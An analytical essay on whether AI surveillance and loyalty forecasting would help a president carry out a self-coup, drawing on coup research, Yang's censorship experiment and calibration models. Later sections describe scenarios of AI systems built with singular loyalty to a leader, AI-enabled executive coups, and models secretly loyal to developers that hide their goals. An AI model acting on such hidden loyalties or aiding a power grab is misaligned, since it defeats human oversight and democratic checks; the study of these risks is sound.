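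Kuran argues that people hide their opposition while it looks weak, so a slight increase in its apparent size can bring many of them into the open. In his model, the government's strongest private supporters abandon it last. Private feeling therefore still affects who defects early, and a ruler who could read it would gain something. The model fits commanders less well than crowds, because Kuran assumes that each person has too little influence to consider his own effect on the outcome. The officer outside parliament has to consider his. Kuran also excludes coups that merely replace one set of leaders with another.

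In a coordination game, the president could know every commander's wishes perfectly and still be unable to predict whether they will obey. Suppose all ten commanders have a threshold of five. They will all obey if each expects the others to obey, and all refuse if each expects the others to refuse. Granovetter's calculation predicts obedience because it starts with no refusals, but commanders who anticipate one another can refuse without first seeing anyone else do so.

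Plotters seem to form some view of their chances before they act. In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) argues that they move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so a success rate near one-half reflects the risks they will accept. But plotters might also succeed about half the time if they were guessing, so the rate alone is weak evidence about how well anyone can foresee the result.

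### Measuring expectations as well as opinions

A defender of the claim could reply that an incumbent can monitor both officers' opinions and what they expect each other to do. Officers write about each other as well as the president. One might tell a friend that the armored brigade would never move against parliament, or that everyone in his unit would follow orders. A program that can pick out complaints could presumably pick out predictions too.

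Knowing what commanders expect of each other would sometimes be very useful to a president. Suppose eight of the ten commanders oppose closing parliament, but each believes he is the only one. A president who knew only their private views would give up, but one who also knew their beliefs about each other would see that they will probably obey, because each thinks he would be refusing alone. The commanders themselves would not know this, because only someone who could observe all ten would.

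Expectations, however, can change much faster than opinions. Orbach recounts that in Germany in July 1944, officers who were half persuaded in the early afternoon were deserting the conspiracy by late afternoon. A week-old estimate of what they expected would have been useless by then. An incumbent who kept monitoring messages during the crisis might learn by noon that one garrison was wavering. That would help him respond, but it would come too late to help him decide whether to begin the self-coup.

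The president's announcement also changes what he is trying to measure. Before it, most officers have no settled belief about who would help close parliament, because nobody has asked them to. Their messages from the previous month describe expectations about ordinary politics. After the announcement, they all have the same news at once, and each starts watching the others. One televised resignation could then show each of the eight isolated opponents that he is not alone.

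Perhaps a leader could predict the effect of the announcement as well, since he chooses its wording and timing, but he would also have to anticipate the replies. *Public communication in regime change games* (2026) models a contest in which neither the state nor its opponents know beforehand how many committed partisans will attack regardless. In the model, a regime close to collapse does best to avoid propaganda, while its opponents spread counter-propaganda. This suggests that loudly claiming victory is not always a leader's best move. However, the model assumes the uncertainty about partisans, so it cannot show that surveillance would fail to remove it.

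So measuring expectations strengthens the case for surveillance, particularly before a self-coup, when officers know little about one another. It is a much less convincing way to predict how they will behave after the announcement.

### What carries over to a self-coup

A president's orders come down the usual chain of command, so an officer who is unsure what to do will probably obey and expect his colleagues to do the same. Singh's plotters have to create that expectation. The president can also often use the state broadcaster without capturing it, and he may not need many active supporters. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. This would help explain why self-coups succeed more often than ordinary coups, even if presidents don't know who is loyal.

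Officers in a self-coup, however, may have less need to make the same choice as other officers. In a coup, an officer who backs the wrong side may end up in a gunfight with another unit. In a self-coup, a commander who dislikes an order to surround parliament can report that his vehicles have broken down. If he can stall without anyone noticing, he does not have to know what other commanders are doing, and his private attitude may decide whether he obeys. Forecasting what individual officers will do would then work better for self-coups than Singh's research on coups implies.

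A court ruling or a parliamentary vote against the president can also coordinate commanders, because it reaches them all at about the same time and gives each a reason to think that others will refuse to obey. The Japanese emperor's order had a similar effect in 1936, though few courts have as much authority as he had.

Singh's finding that public opinion makes no difference is probably the one that applies least to self-coups. As he explains in Good Authority, most coups are over before civilians can mobilize. But a self-coup may need the cooperation of judges, legislators and civil servants for weeks, which gives them time to see how the public responds.

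Singh's statistics cover military coups, and nobody seems to have repeated his tests on self-coups. The closest case in his book is the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991. The plotters held high office and included the defense minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, but it was not a self-coup because they were acting against their own president, Mikhail Gorbachev. In Orbach's summary of Singh's account, they had far more force than their opponents, the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic. Yeltsin's side spread misinformation that officers and soldiers were abandoning the plotters in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey, and called off an attack on the parliament building at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterward.

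The plotters had the KGB on their side but still did not know whether soldiers would follow their orders. If the soldiers would have obeyed, a reliable forecast might have saved the coup. But if the rumors persuaded the soldiers that everyone else was deserting, a forecast that was accurate on the first morning could have been wrong two days later.

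## The case that office and obedient machines matter more than information

The Soviet plotters of 1991 were moving against their own president, so soldiers had good reason to doubt that their orders were lawful. Soldiers have that doubt much less often when the orders come from a sitting president. One view is that holding office is most of what an incumbent needs, because it makes people more likely to obey, and that knowing who would refuse adds little. Another view is that AI systems could eventually do the work of soldiers and officials without ever refusing, which would make human obedience unnecessary. Information about loyalty is secondary in both views.

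### What the office supplies

Armies could hardly function if every soldier checked the legal basis of every order, so military law generally presumes that orders are valid. In the United States, a soldier disobeys an order to perform a military duty at his own risk, unless the order is patently illegal. Many orders in a self-coup look ordinary to those who receive them. For example, a captain told to guard the parliament building may not learn until hours later that he is there to keep legislators out.

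The president also decides who holds many of the important posts. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that in a typical executive coup, a head of state gradually fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to centralize power, until no checks remain. Davidson considers Venezuela the best example. It had been a healthy democracy for decades, but most observers regarded it as authoritarian by 2020.

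Much of that process falls outside definitions of a self-coup that require a concrete illegal act. But it makes such an act easier, and sometimes unnecessary. A president with friendly judges may never have to give an order that his subordinates recognize as illegal. This view fits well with Zhu's explanation that incumbents usually succeed because they control courts, legislatures and security services.

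### Setting forces against each other

An incumbent can also build up forces that compete with the army, such as a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a militia. The political scientist Erica De Bruin has tested how well this counterbalancing works. She told Hamilton College that the crucial feature of such a force is that it reports to the regime independently of the military chain of command, perhaps through the interior ministry. These forces also have access to the places plotters need to seize.

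In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) says she compiled data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years from more than 2,200 sources, including government documents and coup participants' memoirs. Many earlier studies had looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and survived, so she also included those who fell.

De Bruin (2018) found in *Preventing Coups d'état* that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. It works mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist. A presidential guard, for example, can expect new rulers to demote or disband it, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. In the 16 coup attempts that De Bruin examined in detail, 12 of which failed, soldiers' fear of losing their position mattered much more than any difficulty the plotters had in coordinating separate forces.

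But counterbalancing does not deter coup attempts, and the risk of an attempt is higher in the year after a leader creates a new counterweight. De Bruin attributes this to the army's resentment of its new rival, but she acknowledges that her data cannot rule out the reverse, that leaders create new forces because they already expect a coup. An armed counterweight also makes an attempt more likely to turn into a civil war.

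The increase in risk depends on the type of force. De Bruin found it for new militias and new intelligence services, but found no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarized police. The result for intelligence services may count against the view that surveillance is the incumbent's main advantage, because a president who founds a service to watch his officers may provoke them. But the risk may also have come first, if he founded the service because he had heard rumors of a plot.

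A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) wanted to see how the results for coup success would change if counterbalancing were measured in other ways. Based on his own research, he was also unimpressed with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups.

These findings all concern coups against leaders. De Bruin says her book is about traditional military coups rather than self-coups, and that she would now be more explicit about how far it applies to anything else.

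Part of the argument probably carries over to self-coups. A guard that would lose its position under the next government has a reason to help the president stay, and his orders reach it through fewer people. But the guard has to do more in a self-coup than in defending against a coup. Soldiers who would fight to stop plotters from shooting the president might still balk at arresting legislators, and the regular army might intervene against the guard.

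A leader who relies on a guard also depends heavily on its commander's loyalty. Nguema was commanding Gabon's Republican Guard, the force meant to protect Ali Bongo, when he overthrew Bongo.

### Appointing loyal people takes some idea of who they are

A president who wants to promote loyal officers has to find them first. Suppose that one in five of the candidates for a command would refuse an order to close parliament. A president who dismisses the current commander and picks a successor without any information has exchanged one 20% risk for another. Now suppose he uses the method from the earlier examples, which classifies nine people in ten correctly, and he appoints someone whom it clears. The chance that his appointee would refuse is then

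(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 2.7%.

With a method that is right only six times in ten, the chance is 14%.

Office and information look more like complements than rivals. In this example, appointment power achieves nothing without information, and a president who has information but cannot replace the commander can only wait for a better moment or try to work around him.

Someone who thinks office matters more than information could answer that appointments create loyalty as well as rewarding it. A colonel whom the president promotes over fifty more senior officers knows that nobody else would have chosen him, and that he will probably lose the post if the president falls. The president would then not need to know what the colonel thought before the promotion.

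The known cases are discouraging for presidents who rely on promotion to secure loyalty. Doumbouya and Nguema both turned on leaders who had favored them, and President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea appointed associates from his old school before his martial law failed in 2024. But these cases are well known because the appointments failed to protect the leader. Appointees who obeyed attract much less attention, so these cases are poor evidence of how often promotion produces loyalty.

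The president might also need only a few loyal people. Davidson told AXRP that if 10% of a military's AI systems were loyal to a coup leader and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis, that would be enough for a coup. The same could be true of human soldiers, and finding a few enthusiasts seems easier than identifying everyone who might refuse.

But enthusiasts are rare and many other officers pretend to be enthusiastic, so a search for enthusiasts would wrongly pick out many officers, just as a search for rare refusers does. Most of the officers wrongly picked as enthusiasts might go along anyway, but one of them could warn parliament.

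### Machines that would not refuse

Davidson and colleagues agree that even dictators depend on other people, but they expect AI to remove that dependence. A leader has to earn a soldier's allegiance and then keep it. Developers could instead design AI systems to obey one person or a small group, which Davidson and colleagues call singular loyalty. If such systems did the work of soldiers and civil servants, a head of state would not need to persuade people to cooperate or watch them for disloyalty.

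They do not expect this by default, because there would be pressure to make government AI follow the law. But leaders would want loyal systems and have the authority to press for them. It is also hard to specify what a system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal. In a war or another emergency, a government could rush systems into use before anyone had settled the question. In one of their scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority.

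On the AXRP podcast, Davidson described a version in which the president doesn't need to be especially cunning. Tension with China pushes the United States to automate its forces quickly. The president argues that military AI should obviously follow the commander-in-chief, since drones have never had a check on whether their orders were legal. Critics object that he could use such an army for a coup, but he has already punished people who opposed him, and he gets his way.

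After that, the president uses no more force than he has to. Machines clear a protest that soldiers might have refused to clear, and he fires or jails officials who will not go along. Resistance fades as it becomes obvious that nobody can stop him. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the military, but he is not confident that its text would make a loyal robot army illegal. In this story, the president gets the obedient machines through his office, so the two advantages work together.

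Davidson and colleagues also describe an executive coup without military AI. A head of state cites national security to bring all advanced AI development under a new agency, and gains sole access to systems that are better than any human at political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis. His party wins landslide elections. He uses the systems to monitor the population and bring selective lawsuits against opponents. He then uses them to carry out a cyberattack, which he blames on a foreign power as a pretext for emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature and meets no serious opposition.

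The surveillance in this scenario targets the public and the president's opponents, not officials who might refuse an order. Elsewhere, Davidson and colleagues attribute wider surveillance to cheap labor, because governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully.

*Gradual Disempowerment* reaches a similar conclusion about the police, the intelligence services and the army without assuming that anyone is planning a coup. Automation would weaken two restraints that these forces place on a government. They can refuse particular orders. The government also has to avoid antagonizing them, or doing too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they could then overthrow it or stand aside while others do.

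The paper expects states to automate anyway, for efficiency and to keep up with other countries. If the state can control AI officials, they would also appeal to rulers because they do not build their own power or defy orders on grounds of conscience. A president could therefore inherit an obedient state that earlier governments had built for other reasons.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that people already in political power could use automated forces for a self-coup. It discusses surveillance and AI lie detection mainly as ways for a regime to identify dissenters and make its rule last. This suggests that monitoring is more useful for keeping power than for seizing it. But the paper also mentions that surveillance could expose a group plotting a coup, which might help an incumbent at any stage.

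### Doubts about loyalty move to the machines

A president who replaces officers with AI still has to judge loyalty, because he has to know whether the AI would obey. This is easier in some ways, since testers can give a system the same simulated order a thousand times with small variations, which nobody can do with a general.

The tests might mislead the president, though. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems could be secretly loyal to someone else, most likely an executive of the company that built them, and researchers have already built demonstration systems that hide their goals until they can act on them. Copies of one model will also tend to behave alike, so misjudging a model could lose him every unit that runs on it, rather than the brigade he might lose by misjudging one general.

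People also have to build, buy and install the machines, and they can refuse. Engineers could insist that the systems check whether orders are legal, generals could oppose the purchase, and a court could block it. In Davidson and colleagues' civil service scenario, officials resign in protest while the president pushes ahead. Forecasting who would refuse might be useful at that stage, although it is harder to refuse a lawful equipment contract than an order to lock out a parliament.

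A new regime also needs the cooperation of people other than soldiers and officials. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power after discontent spread through society, because the country could not function well without that cooperation. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace those people too, but that requires automating much of an economy as well as an army.

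### How far governments have automated

AI has improved quickly since Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025. But singular loyalty also depends on institutions using AI systems, and armed forces have only partly adopted them.

The United States is reorganizing its military around autonomous weapons. In July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the twelfth of the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in operations (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*).

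The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start work late in 2027 and will develop autonomous and robotic capabilities across the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Each service will set up its own component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). At the beginning of December, the Pentagon was still setting deadlines to firm up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

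These plans are for headquarters and do not show how many soldiers machines have replaced. A new command also adds commanders and staff officers, who could refuse an illegal order before it reached any machine. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that military AI followed instructions and left human operators responsible for legality. As long as that is true, the operators' loyalty matters. Most presidents who might attempt a self-coup probably command forces much less automated than those of the United States.

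It is harder to judge how far ministries have automated. The Trump administration's 2025 review of federal employees used AI to evaluate officials rather than to do their jobs. Many posts that matter in a self-coup also exist because the law requires a particular person's approval. A prosecutor signs a warrant, and an election official certifies a count. Even if software drafts the certificate, the official can still refuse to sign it. To remove that official, a president would have to change the law as well as automate the work. Davidson and colleagues are especially worried about loyal AI in bodies such as electoral commissions, which exist to check the executive.

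### When each advantage would matter most

A simple calculation suggests that automation could at first make loyalty forecasting more useful, even though fewer people would be in a position to refuse.

Suppose a self-coup fails if any one of n people refuses, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. Without a forecast, the chance that everyone obeys is 0.8ⁿ. If the president can fill every post with someone the 90%-accurate method has cleared, each has a 2.7% chance of refusing, and the chance that everyone obeys rises to 0.973ⁿ.

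| People who could stop the self-coup (n) | All obey without a forecast | All obey with a forecast | Gain from forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | none |
| 1 | 80% | 97% | 17 points |
| 10 | 11% | 76% | 65 points |
| 50 | almost 0% | 25% | 25 points |
| 200 | almost 0% | 0.4% | under 1 point |

When the president needs 200 people, even a good loyalty forecast can't make the plan work, because a few of the people predicted to be loyal would still refuse. The forecast is most useful when he needs about ten. Automating the army enough to reduce the number from 200 to ten would therefore make loyalty forecasting much more useful, but further automation would then make it useless.

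The exact numbers mean little because they assume that any refusal would defeat the plan and that people decide independently, which Singh's work gives good reason to doubt. If the plan could survive some refusals, forecasting would be most useful in larger groups. But knowing officers' loyalties may well matter most in a partly automated force, where a handful of them control a great deal of firepower.

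Obedient machines would matter more than loyalty forecasting only if they could do every job in which a refusal might stop the self-coup, including passing on the president's orders. The president would also have to be confident that the machines were loyal to him. No country's armed forces seem close to meeting these conditions today, though a small automated force might be enough if everyone else stayed passive. Davidson and colleagues propose rules to keep any one person from controlling such a force.

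The power to appoint could matter more than forecasting loyalty if the president could appoint freely and promotion itself made people loyal. Suppose promotion cut each person's chance of refusing from 20% to 5%. There would then be a 60% chance that all ten appointees would obey, without any forecast. If the president instead chose ten people using forecasts that were right 60% of the time, the chance would be only 21%, but with forecasts that were right 90% of the time it would be 76%. Which matters more therefore depends on how accurate the forecasts are and how much gratitude and dependence change people's behavior.

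Weak appointment powers reduce the value of both. The US Senate has to confirm generals, for example, and in many countries judges serve fixed terms. Among ten people, the method would flag two or three on average, so a president would not need to replace everyone. If he could replace nobody, the chance that all ten obeyed would stay at 11% however much he knew about them. He could still use the forecast to decide not to try, or to wait until they changed their minds.

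## The case that surveillance misleads the ruler who relies on it

A forecast that is right nine times in ten may become less accurate once officials learn that someone is reading their messages, because they will start writing what the president wants to read. Monitoring would then make officials look more loyal than they are, and a president who trusted the result might attempt a self-coup that his own officers defeat.

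### The dictator's dilemma

In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Wintrobe (2012) argues that a dictator cannot use threats or money to find out whether people genuinely support him. The more they fear him, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, so he knows less about what they think. A review of Wintrobe's work from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, adds that most opponents pose as supporters because the dictator has the power to repress them.

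Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania had a large and feared secret police, but he seems not to have known how unpopular he was. In December 1989 he addressed a mass rally in Bucharest and the crowd turned on him. Four days later a firing squad shot him and his wife.

Officers and officials have stronger reasons than most citizens to pretend to support the president. A shopkeeper who says nothing about politics usually attracts no attention, and his income doesn't depend on what the president thinks of him. But a colonel's next promotion might depend on it, and if his colleagues all praise the president, even his silence may count against him.

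Suppose 30 of a country's 100 colonels privately doubt the president. If admitting doubt only slows an officer's promotion, perhaps 15 will admit it, and the president will see 85% support. If he starts dismissing doubters, perhaps only two will admit it. His apparent support then rises to 98%, though at least as many colonels doubt him as before.

A president in a working democracy probably has better information than a dictator. Until he begins punishing disloyalty, officials can criticize policies and complain about ministers fairly safely, and government archives may hold years of these complaints. The dilemma is therefore likely to be worse after a self-coup than before one. Even before the coup, though, it limits how the president can use what he learns, because each dismissal teaches the remaining officials to be careful.

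Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, also think that AI helps leaders who are still dismantling a democracy more than it helps established autocrats, but for a different reason. China built its surveillance over decades, on top of a dense network of neighborhood committees and local police stations. Governments without such a network can now buy important parts of a surveillance system ready-made.

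### Yang's experiment with ten million posts

*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by the political scientist Eddie Yang, tests whether repression makes AI less accurate. People who fear punishment hide or disguise what they think, so an AI system trained on their writing has few examples of real dissent to learn from. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem."

Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships* describes how Yang collected 10 million Chinese social media posts from the start of the covid pandemic, before platforms had to censor certain discussions of it. He treated them as a sample of what people really thought. He then obtained the model a Chinese social media company used to block posts, and ran it on the 10 million to see which ones it would block today. This let him simulate different amounts of self-censorship and measure how well an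 AI system performed when trained only on what people would still have dared to write.

The more repression there was, the less accurately the AI identified posts to censor. Yang reports that the drop was larger in times of crisis, when people reveal their true preferences, in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) reports that even large amounts of additional self-censored data improved accuracy only negligibly. Posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which Chinese censors did not control, helped significantly, but Pluralistic reports that the AI remained much less accurate than one trained on the full, uncensored set.

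Yang's abstracts give the direction of these effects but not their size, and they contain no separate result for critics of the regime. The size matters because, in the earlier example of a president who needs ten appointees to obey, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% would reduce his chance of success from 76% to 21%, while a fall of two or three points would reduce it much less.

Yang's AI had to recognize posts that a censor would block, which is a different task from forecasting loyalty. An officer can write many such posts and still obey orders. The result for crises is probably the most relevant to a self-coup, because a president would estimate his officers' loyalty in ordinary times, when they write cautiously, and then depend on that estimate in a crisis that he creates.

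Large language models have probably made the shortage of examples less serious, because they learn from huge amounts of text from freer countries, the kind of data that helped in Yang's experiment. Yang (2024) argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not be enough. He points out that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so AI that works in Chinese has to learn largely from a controlled internet. This constraint would hardly affect a president whose officers write in English or Spanish.

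But a well-trained model still needs evidence about each officer. If a general has written nothing about politics for two years, text from abroad cannot reveal what he thinks, because it can only help the model interpret hints he has left.

### The calibration dilemma

A system that predicts disloyalty gives each person a score, and the ruler has to decide how high a score counts as a warning. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, calls this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A lower threshold misses fewer real opponents but catches more innocent people, some of whom become opponents as a result. Better AI can reduce the number of mistakes, but the ruler still has to choose which kind he would rather risk.

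If a president planning a self-coup removes officers on weak evidence of disloyalty, he might transfer dozens who would have obeyed him and alert everyone else that he is planning something. If he waits for strong evidence, he might leave in place a commander who will refuse his orders.

Anastasopoulos and Lian give two reasons why the predictions themselves get worse. The first is that people adapt by inventing code words, leaving their phones at home or moving to private chats, so what a model learned last month may be out of date. In China's protests of November 2022 against covid lockdowns, people held up blank sheets of paper, which contained nothing for a filter to detect. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, adds that outsiders often cannot interpret the slang and wordplay of Chinese internet users. Military officers also have their own jargon and private jokes.

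Surveillance can also mislead rulers because subordinates distort the data. Local officials may suppress warnings when leaders demand stability and exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have a reason to overstate their accuracy. During a bank scandal in Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly switched depositors' covid health codes to red to stop them from travelling to protest, so those codes did not reflect the depositors' health.

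A loyalty system would give ministers similar temptations. A defense minister who has assured the president that the army is united will not want to show him a list of forty colonels whose loyalty is in doubt, and a minister who wants a rival's job may want to add the rival's name to a list of suspects.

The evidence in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* concerns whole populations. Besides the Chinese cases, it includes cameras used to detect women without headscarves in Iran and facial recognition in the Moscow subway. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI does better with known individuals in controlled settings. Officials fit that description well, because a government knows who they are and where they work. Refusers may also be much more common among officials than dissidents are among the public. But the tasks they say AI does well in such settings are confirming identities, filtering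 predictable content and sorting leads for people to review, not predicting how someone would respond to an unprecedented order.

### Whether officials can hide as easily as citizens

A defender of surveillance could answer that officials can't adapt as the public does. A citizen who distrusts a messaging app can delete it, but a civil servant has to use the ministry's email and file system to do the job.

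This reply works better for conduct than for opinions. An official has to approve a payment on a government computer, but she can discuss the president with a colleague on a walk. If she knows she is monitored, her official messages will probably show the payment but not what she thinks of the president.

Conduct may be more useful evidence than emails because it is harder to fake. Anyone can write a flattering email in a minute. A prosecutor who once resigned rather than sign an improper warrant has shown how she treats such orders, even if all her emails since have been polite. Her resignation also happened before the monitoring began, so she couldn't have staged it for an AI system.

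Most officials have never faced such a choice, however, so their records contain nothing similar. And a president hardly needs AI to identify a prosecutor who resigned in protest. AI would be more useful if it could combine many small signs, such as slow replies to doubtful requests or frequent questions to the legal department. But an official who asks many legal questions might be looking for a safe way to obey.

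Signs of this kind also lose their value once people know about them. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If officials discover that delay counts as disloyalty, they will hurry through routine work, and the ruler will then learn little from their speed about how they would treat an order to arrest a judge. Old records don't have this problem, but they become less relevant as people change jobs and opinions.

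### The people who run the surveillance

A president cannot read every officer's messages, so he needs a security service to do it. That service may learn enough to threaten him while protecting him from everyone else.

Dragu and Przeworski modeled the relationship between a ruler and his security agency in *Preventive Repression* (2018). Preventive repression means stopping opponents from organizing before they can endanger the ruler, and it is routine work for specialized security agencies. In the model in their appendix, the ruler makes choices that affect the agency's incentives, and he has to anticipate how it will respond. The agency decides how much effort to divert from protecting him. It also decides how to divide the diverted effort between "politics" (using its influence to gain more for itself at the ruler's expense) and "corruption" (enriching itself in other ways).

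The model is about diverted effort, but an agency that wants influence can also file false reports. It can invent a threat to get a larger budget, or leave its own friends off a list of suspects. Its director may even want the president to fail. The head of the KGB, the official best placed to warn Gorbachev of a coup, joined the attempt against him in August 1991.

Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, use another formal model to show that higher security spending can coincide with a weaker capacity for repression if corruption and similar problems within the security services increase.

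A leader preparing a self-coup is at particular risk from his own intelligence officials. An intelligence director asked to find out which officers would refuse to close parliament can guess what the president intends. He could warn parliament or ask for something in return for his silence. He could also tell the president that everyone is loyal and wait to replace him when the attempt fails. Leaders sometimes give this work to one trusted spymaster, as Fujimori did with Vladimiro Montesinos in Peru, but they then depend on that person.

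AI might reduce the problem. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, an interview published in 2026, the political scientist Molly Roberts told Truex that the difficulty of recruiting, training and monitoring people to do surveillance used to limit governments. A government that uses a machine relies less on people, who may have different incentives, such as protecting friends or becoming president themselves. A program that sorts messages has no such incentives, so it should not distort its results for those reasons unless somebody has tampered with it.

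But people still run these programs. Law describes a report by the research group InterSecLab on leaked documents about surveillance technology that China exports. In these products, AI systems flag suspicious users, and human analysts review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do next. Adjusting the sensitivity changes how many users the system flags, so whoever controls it can change how many enemies the president appears to have.

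AI therefore seems to leave fewer people able to mislead the president, but to give each of them more power to do so. An administrator who can edit a system's output can mislead him about the whole army, while an informer can lie only about the people he knows. The president can at least get a second opinion more easily, because another team can examine the same records, whereas nobody can repeat an informer's private conversation. That team might expose tampering, but it couldn't test either forecast of the army's loyalty before the president gave the order.

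Jennifer Pan, whom Truex interviewed along with Roberts, thinks the fundamental question is who controls AI models and who can access them. China could cut off other governments that relied on Chinese models for surveillance, and American companies could do the same to governments that used theirs. A president could reduce this risk by using a model that his own staff can download and run, but then he would depend on the staff.

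### Fear may work even when the forecasts are poor

Surveillance could help a president even if he learns almost nothing from it. Officers who want to refuse orders together first have to find out who agrees with them. If any conversation might be recorded, each may say nothing and assume that he is alone.

In the public version of this effect, people censor themselves well beyond what the state can monitor. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* calls this the panopticon bluff, after a prison design in which inmates never know when a guard is watching. Anastasopoulos and Lian consider the effect fragile because it depends on the state's reputation for seeing everything, which a few conspicuous mistakes can ruin.

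*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) analyzes a regime so repressive that neither the dictator nor the opposition knows how popular he is. He risks either mobilizing against a threat that does not exist or ignoring a real one, while his opponents do not know how many people would join them. This shared ignorance probably helps a president once he has begun a self-coup, since officers who cannot tell what their colleagues think will tend to follow orders. But it may also discourage him from starting one, because he does not know whether he would win.

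If fear produces the obedience, surveillance gives the president a large advantage that has little to do with foresight. Using surveillance to frighten officers also conflicts with using it to learn what they think, because officers who believe their messages are being read won't write candidly.

There is some evidence that surveillance suppresses protest. *AI-tocracy* combines data on Chinese government contracts for facial-recognition AI with records of social unrest since the early 2010s. Local unrest led governments to buy more of the technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest. Carrozza and colleagues point out that public dissent in China has kept rising nationally, according to the China Dissent Monitor. Both findings could be true if the cameras prevent some protests while unpaid wages and land seizures cause many more.

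Unrest could also have fallen because police found organizers more quickly, with fear playing a smaller part. Unlike street protesters, a general who would refuse an order does not have to gather a crowd first, and he may be able to speak to the two or three commanders who matter without using any device.

Wrongly flagging people as disloyal may create enough resentment to cancel out the benefits of fear. Pan argues that Chinese officials accept many false positives to avoid missing a real opponent, and that public backlash depends on how much of the population suffers. The covid lockdowns provoked protests because they disrupted daily life for so many people. By that reasoning, few people would object if a president wrongly sidelined forty officers. But those officers and their friends might command troops, so their resentment could matter more than that of many civilians.

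Consider again the ten commanders who will refuse once 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 others have refused. Suppose fear of surveillance raises each threshold by one, so that they run from 1 to 10. Nobody goes first, and the president gets complete obedience without knowing anything about his commanders. Now suppose the system wrongly flags one commander, who finds out and is angry enough to refuse alone. If his threshold was 1, nobody follows him. If it was 6, the commanders with thresholds 1 to 5 follow, making six refusals. If he was the most reliable, with a threshold of 10, all ten refuse.

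The chain of refusals stops at the gap the angry commander left, so the number of refusals equals his previous threshold. Wrongly accusing the most loyal commander therefore does the most damage in this group.

Stronger fear would limit the damage. If surveillance had raised each threshold by two, one angry commander would refuse and nobody would follow, although a second angry commander could restart the chain of refusals. A real president might also dismiss the angry commander before giving the order, and many wrongly accused officers would keep quiet to protect their careers. Fear is therefore most likely to outweigh resentment when officers hear of few mistakes, and when the wrongly accused have no troops or have already lost their posts.

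## How accurately AI can tell who would refuse

A president who uses forecasts to decide when to act or whom to move aside needs them to be accurate, while one who keeps officers obedient through fear can manage with poor ones. Much of the disagreement between the four views is therefore about facts: whether anyone can measure loyalty well enough to predict refusal, whether measuring it helped past leaders, and whether governments are now acquiring the means to measure it. Researchers have published a lot on measurement, but nearly all of it concerns tasks that are easier than, or simply different from, predicting who would refuse an illegal order.

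### What a given accuracy would be worth

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* gives the example of a 99% accurate system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it classifies 99% of each group correctly, it will flag about ten threats and about 10,000 innocent people, so about one flagged person in a thousand will be a real threat. A security service that could investigate 20 people a day would need well over a year to check everyone flagged.

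A president planning a self-coup has a much shorter list of people to assess and should expect a much larger share to refuse. If 60 of 200 key people would refuse, a test that is right 80% of the time, both for refusers and for everyone else, correctly flags 48 people and wrongly flags 28. It clears the other 124, of whom 12 would refuse, so the refusal rate is about 10% among those cleared, compared with 30% in the whole group.

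If the president needs ten of these people and picks them at random, the chance that all ten obey is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If he picks ten whom the test has cleared, the chance rises to about 36%, and with a test that is right 95% of the time, it rises to 80%.

| How often the test is right | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Refusal among those cleared | Chance that ten cleared people all obey |
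|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | 30% | 3% |
| 60% | 36 | 56 | 22% | 8% |
| 70% | 42 | 42 | 16% | 19% |
| 80% | 48 | 28 | 10% | 36% |
| 90% | 54 | 14 | 5% | 63% |
| 95% | 57 | 7 | 2% | 80% |

Most of the benefit comes at high levels of accuracy. Going from 60% to 70% accuracy adds 11 points to the president's chances of success, while going from 80% to 90% adds 27. If failure would be three times as bad for him as success would be good, he needs better than a 75% chance before he acts. On these numbers, that requires a test that is about 94% accurate.

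The last column multiplies ten separate chances together, which is correct only if each person decides independently. But officials hear the same news, answer to the same superiors and watch each other, so they are more likely to act alike. The calculation therefore understates both the chance that all ten obey and the chance that many refuse together.

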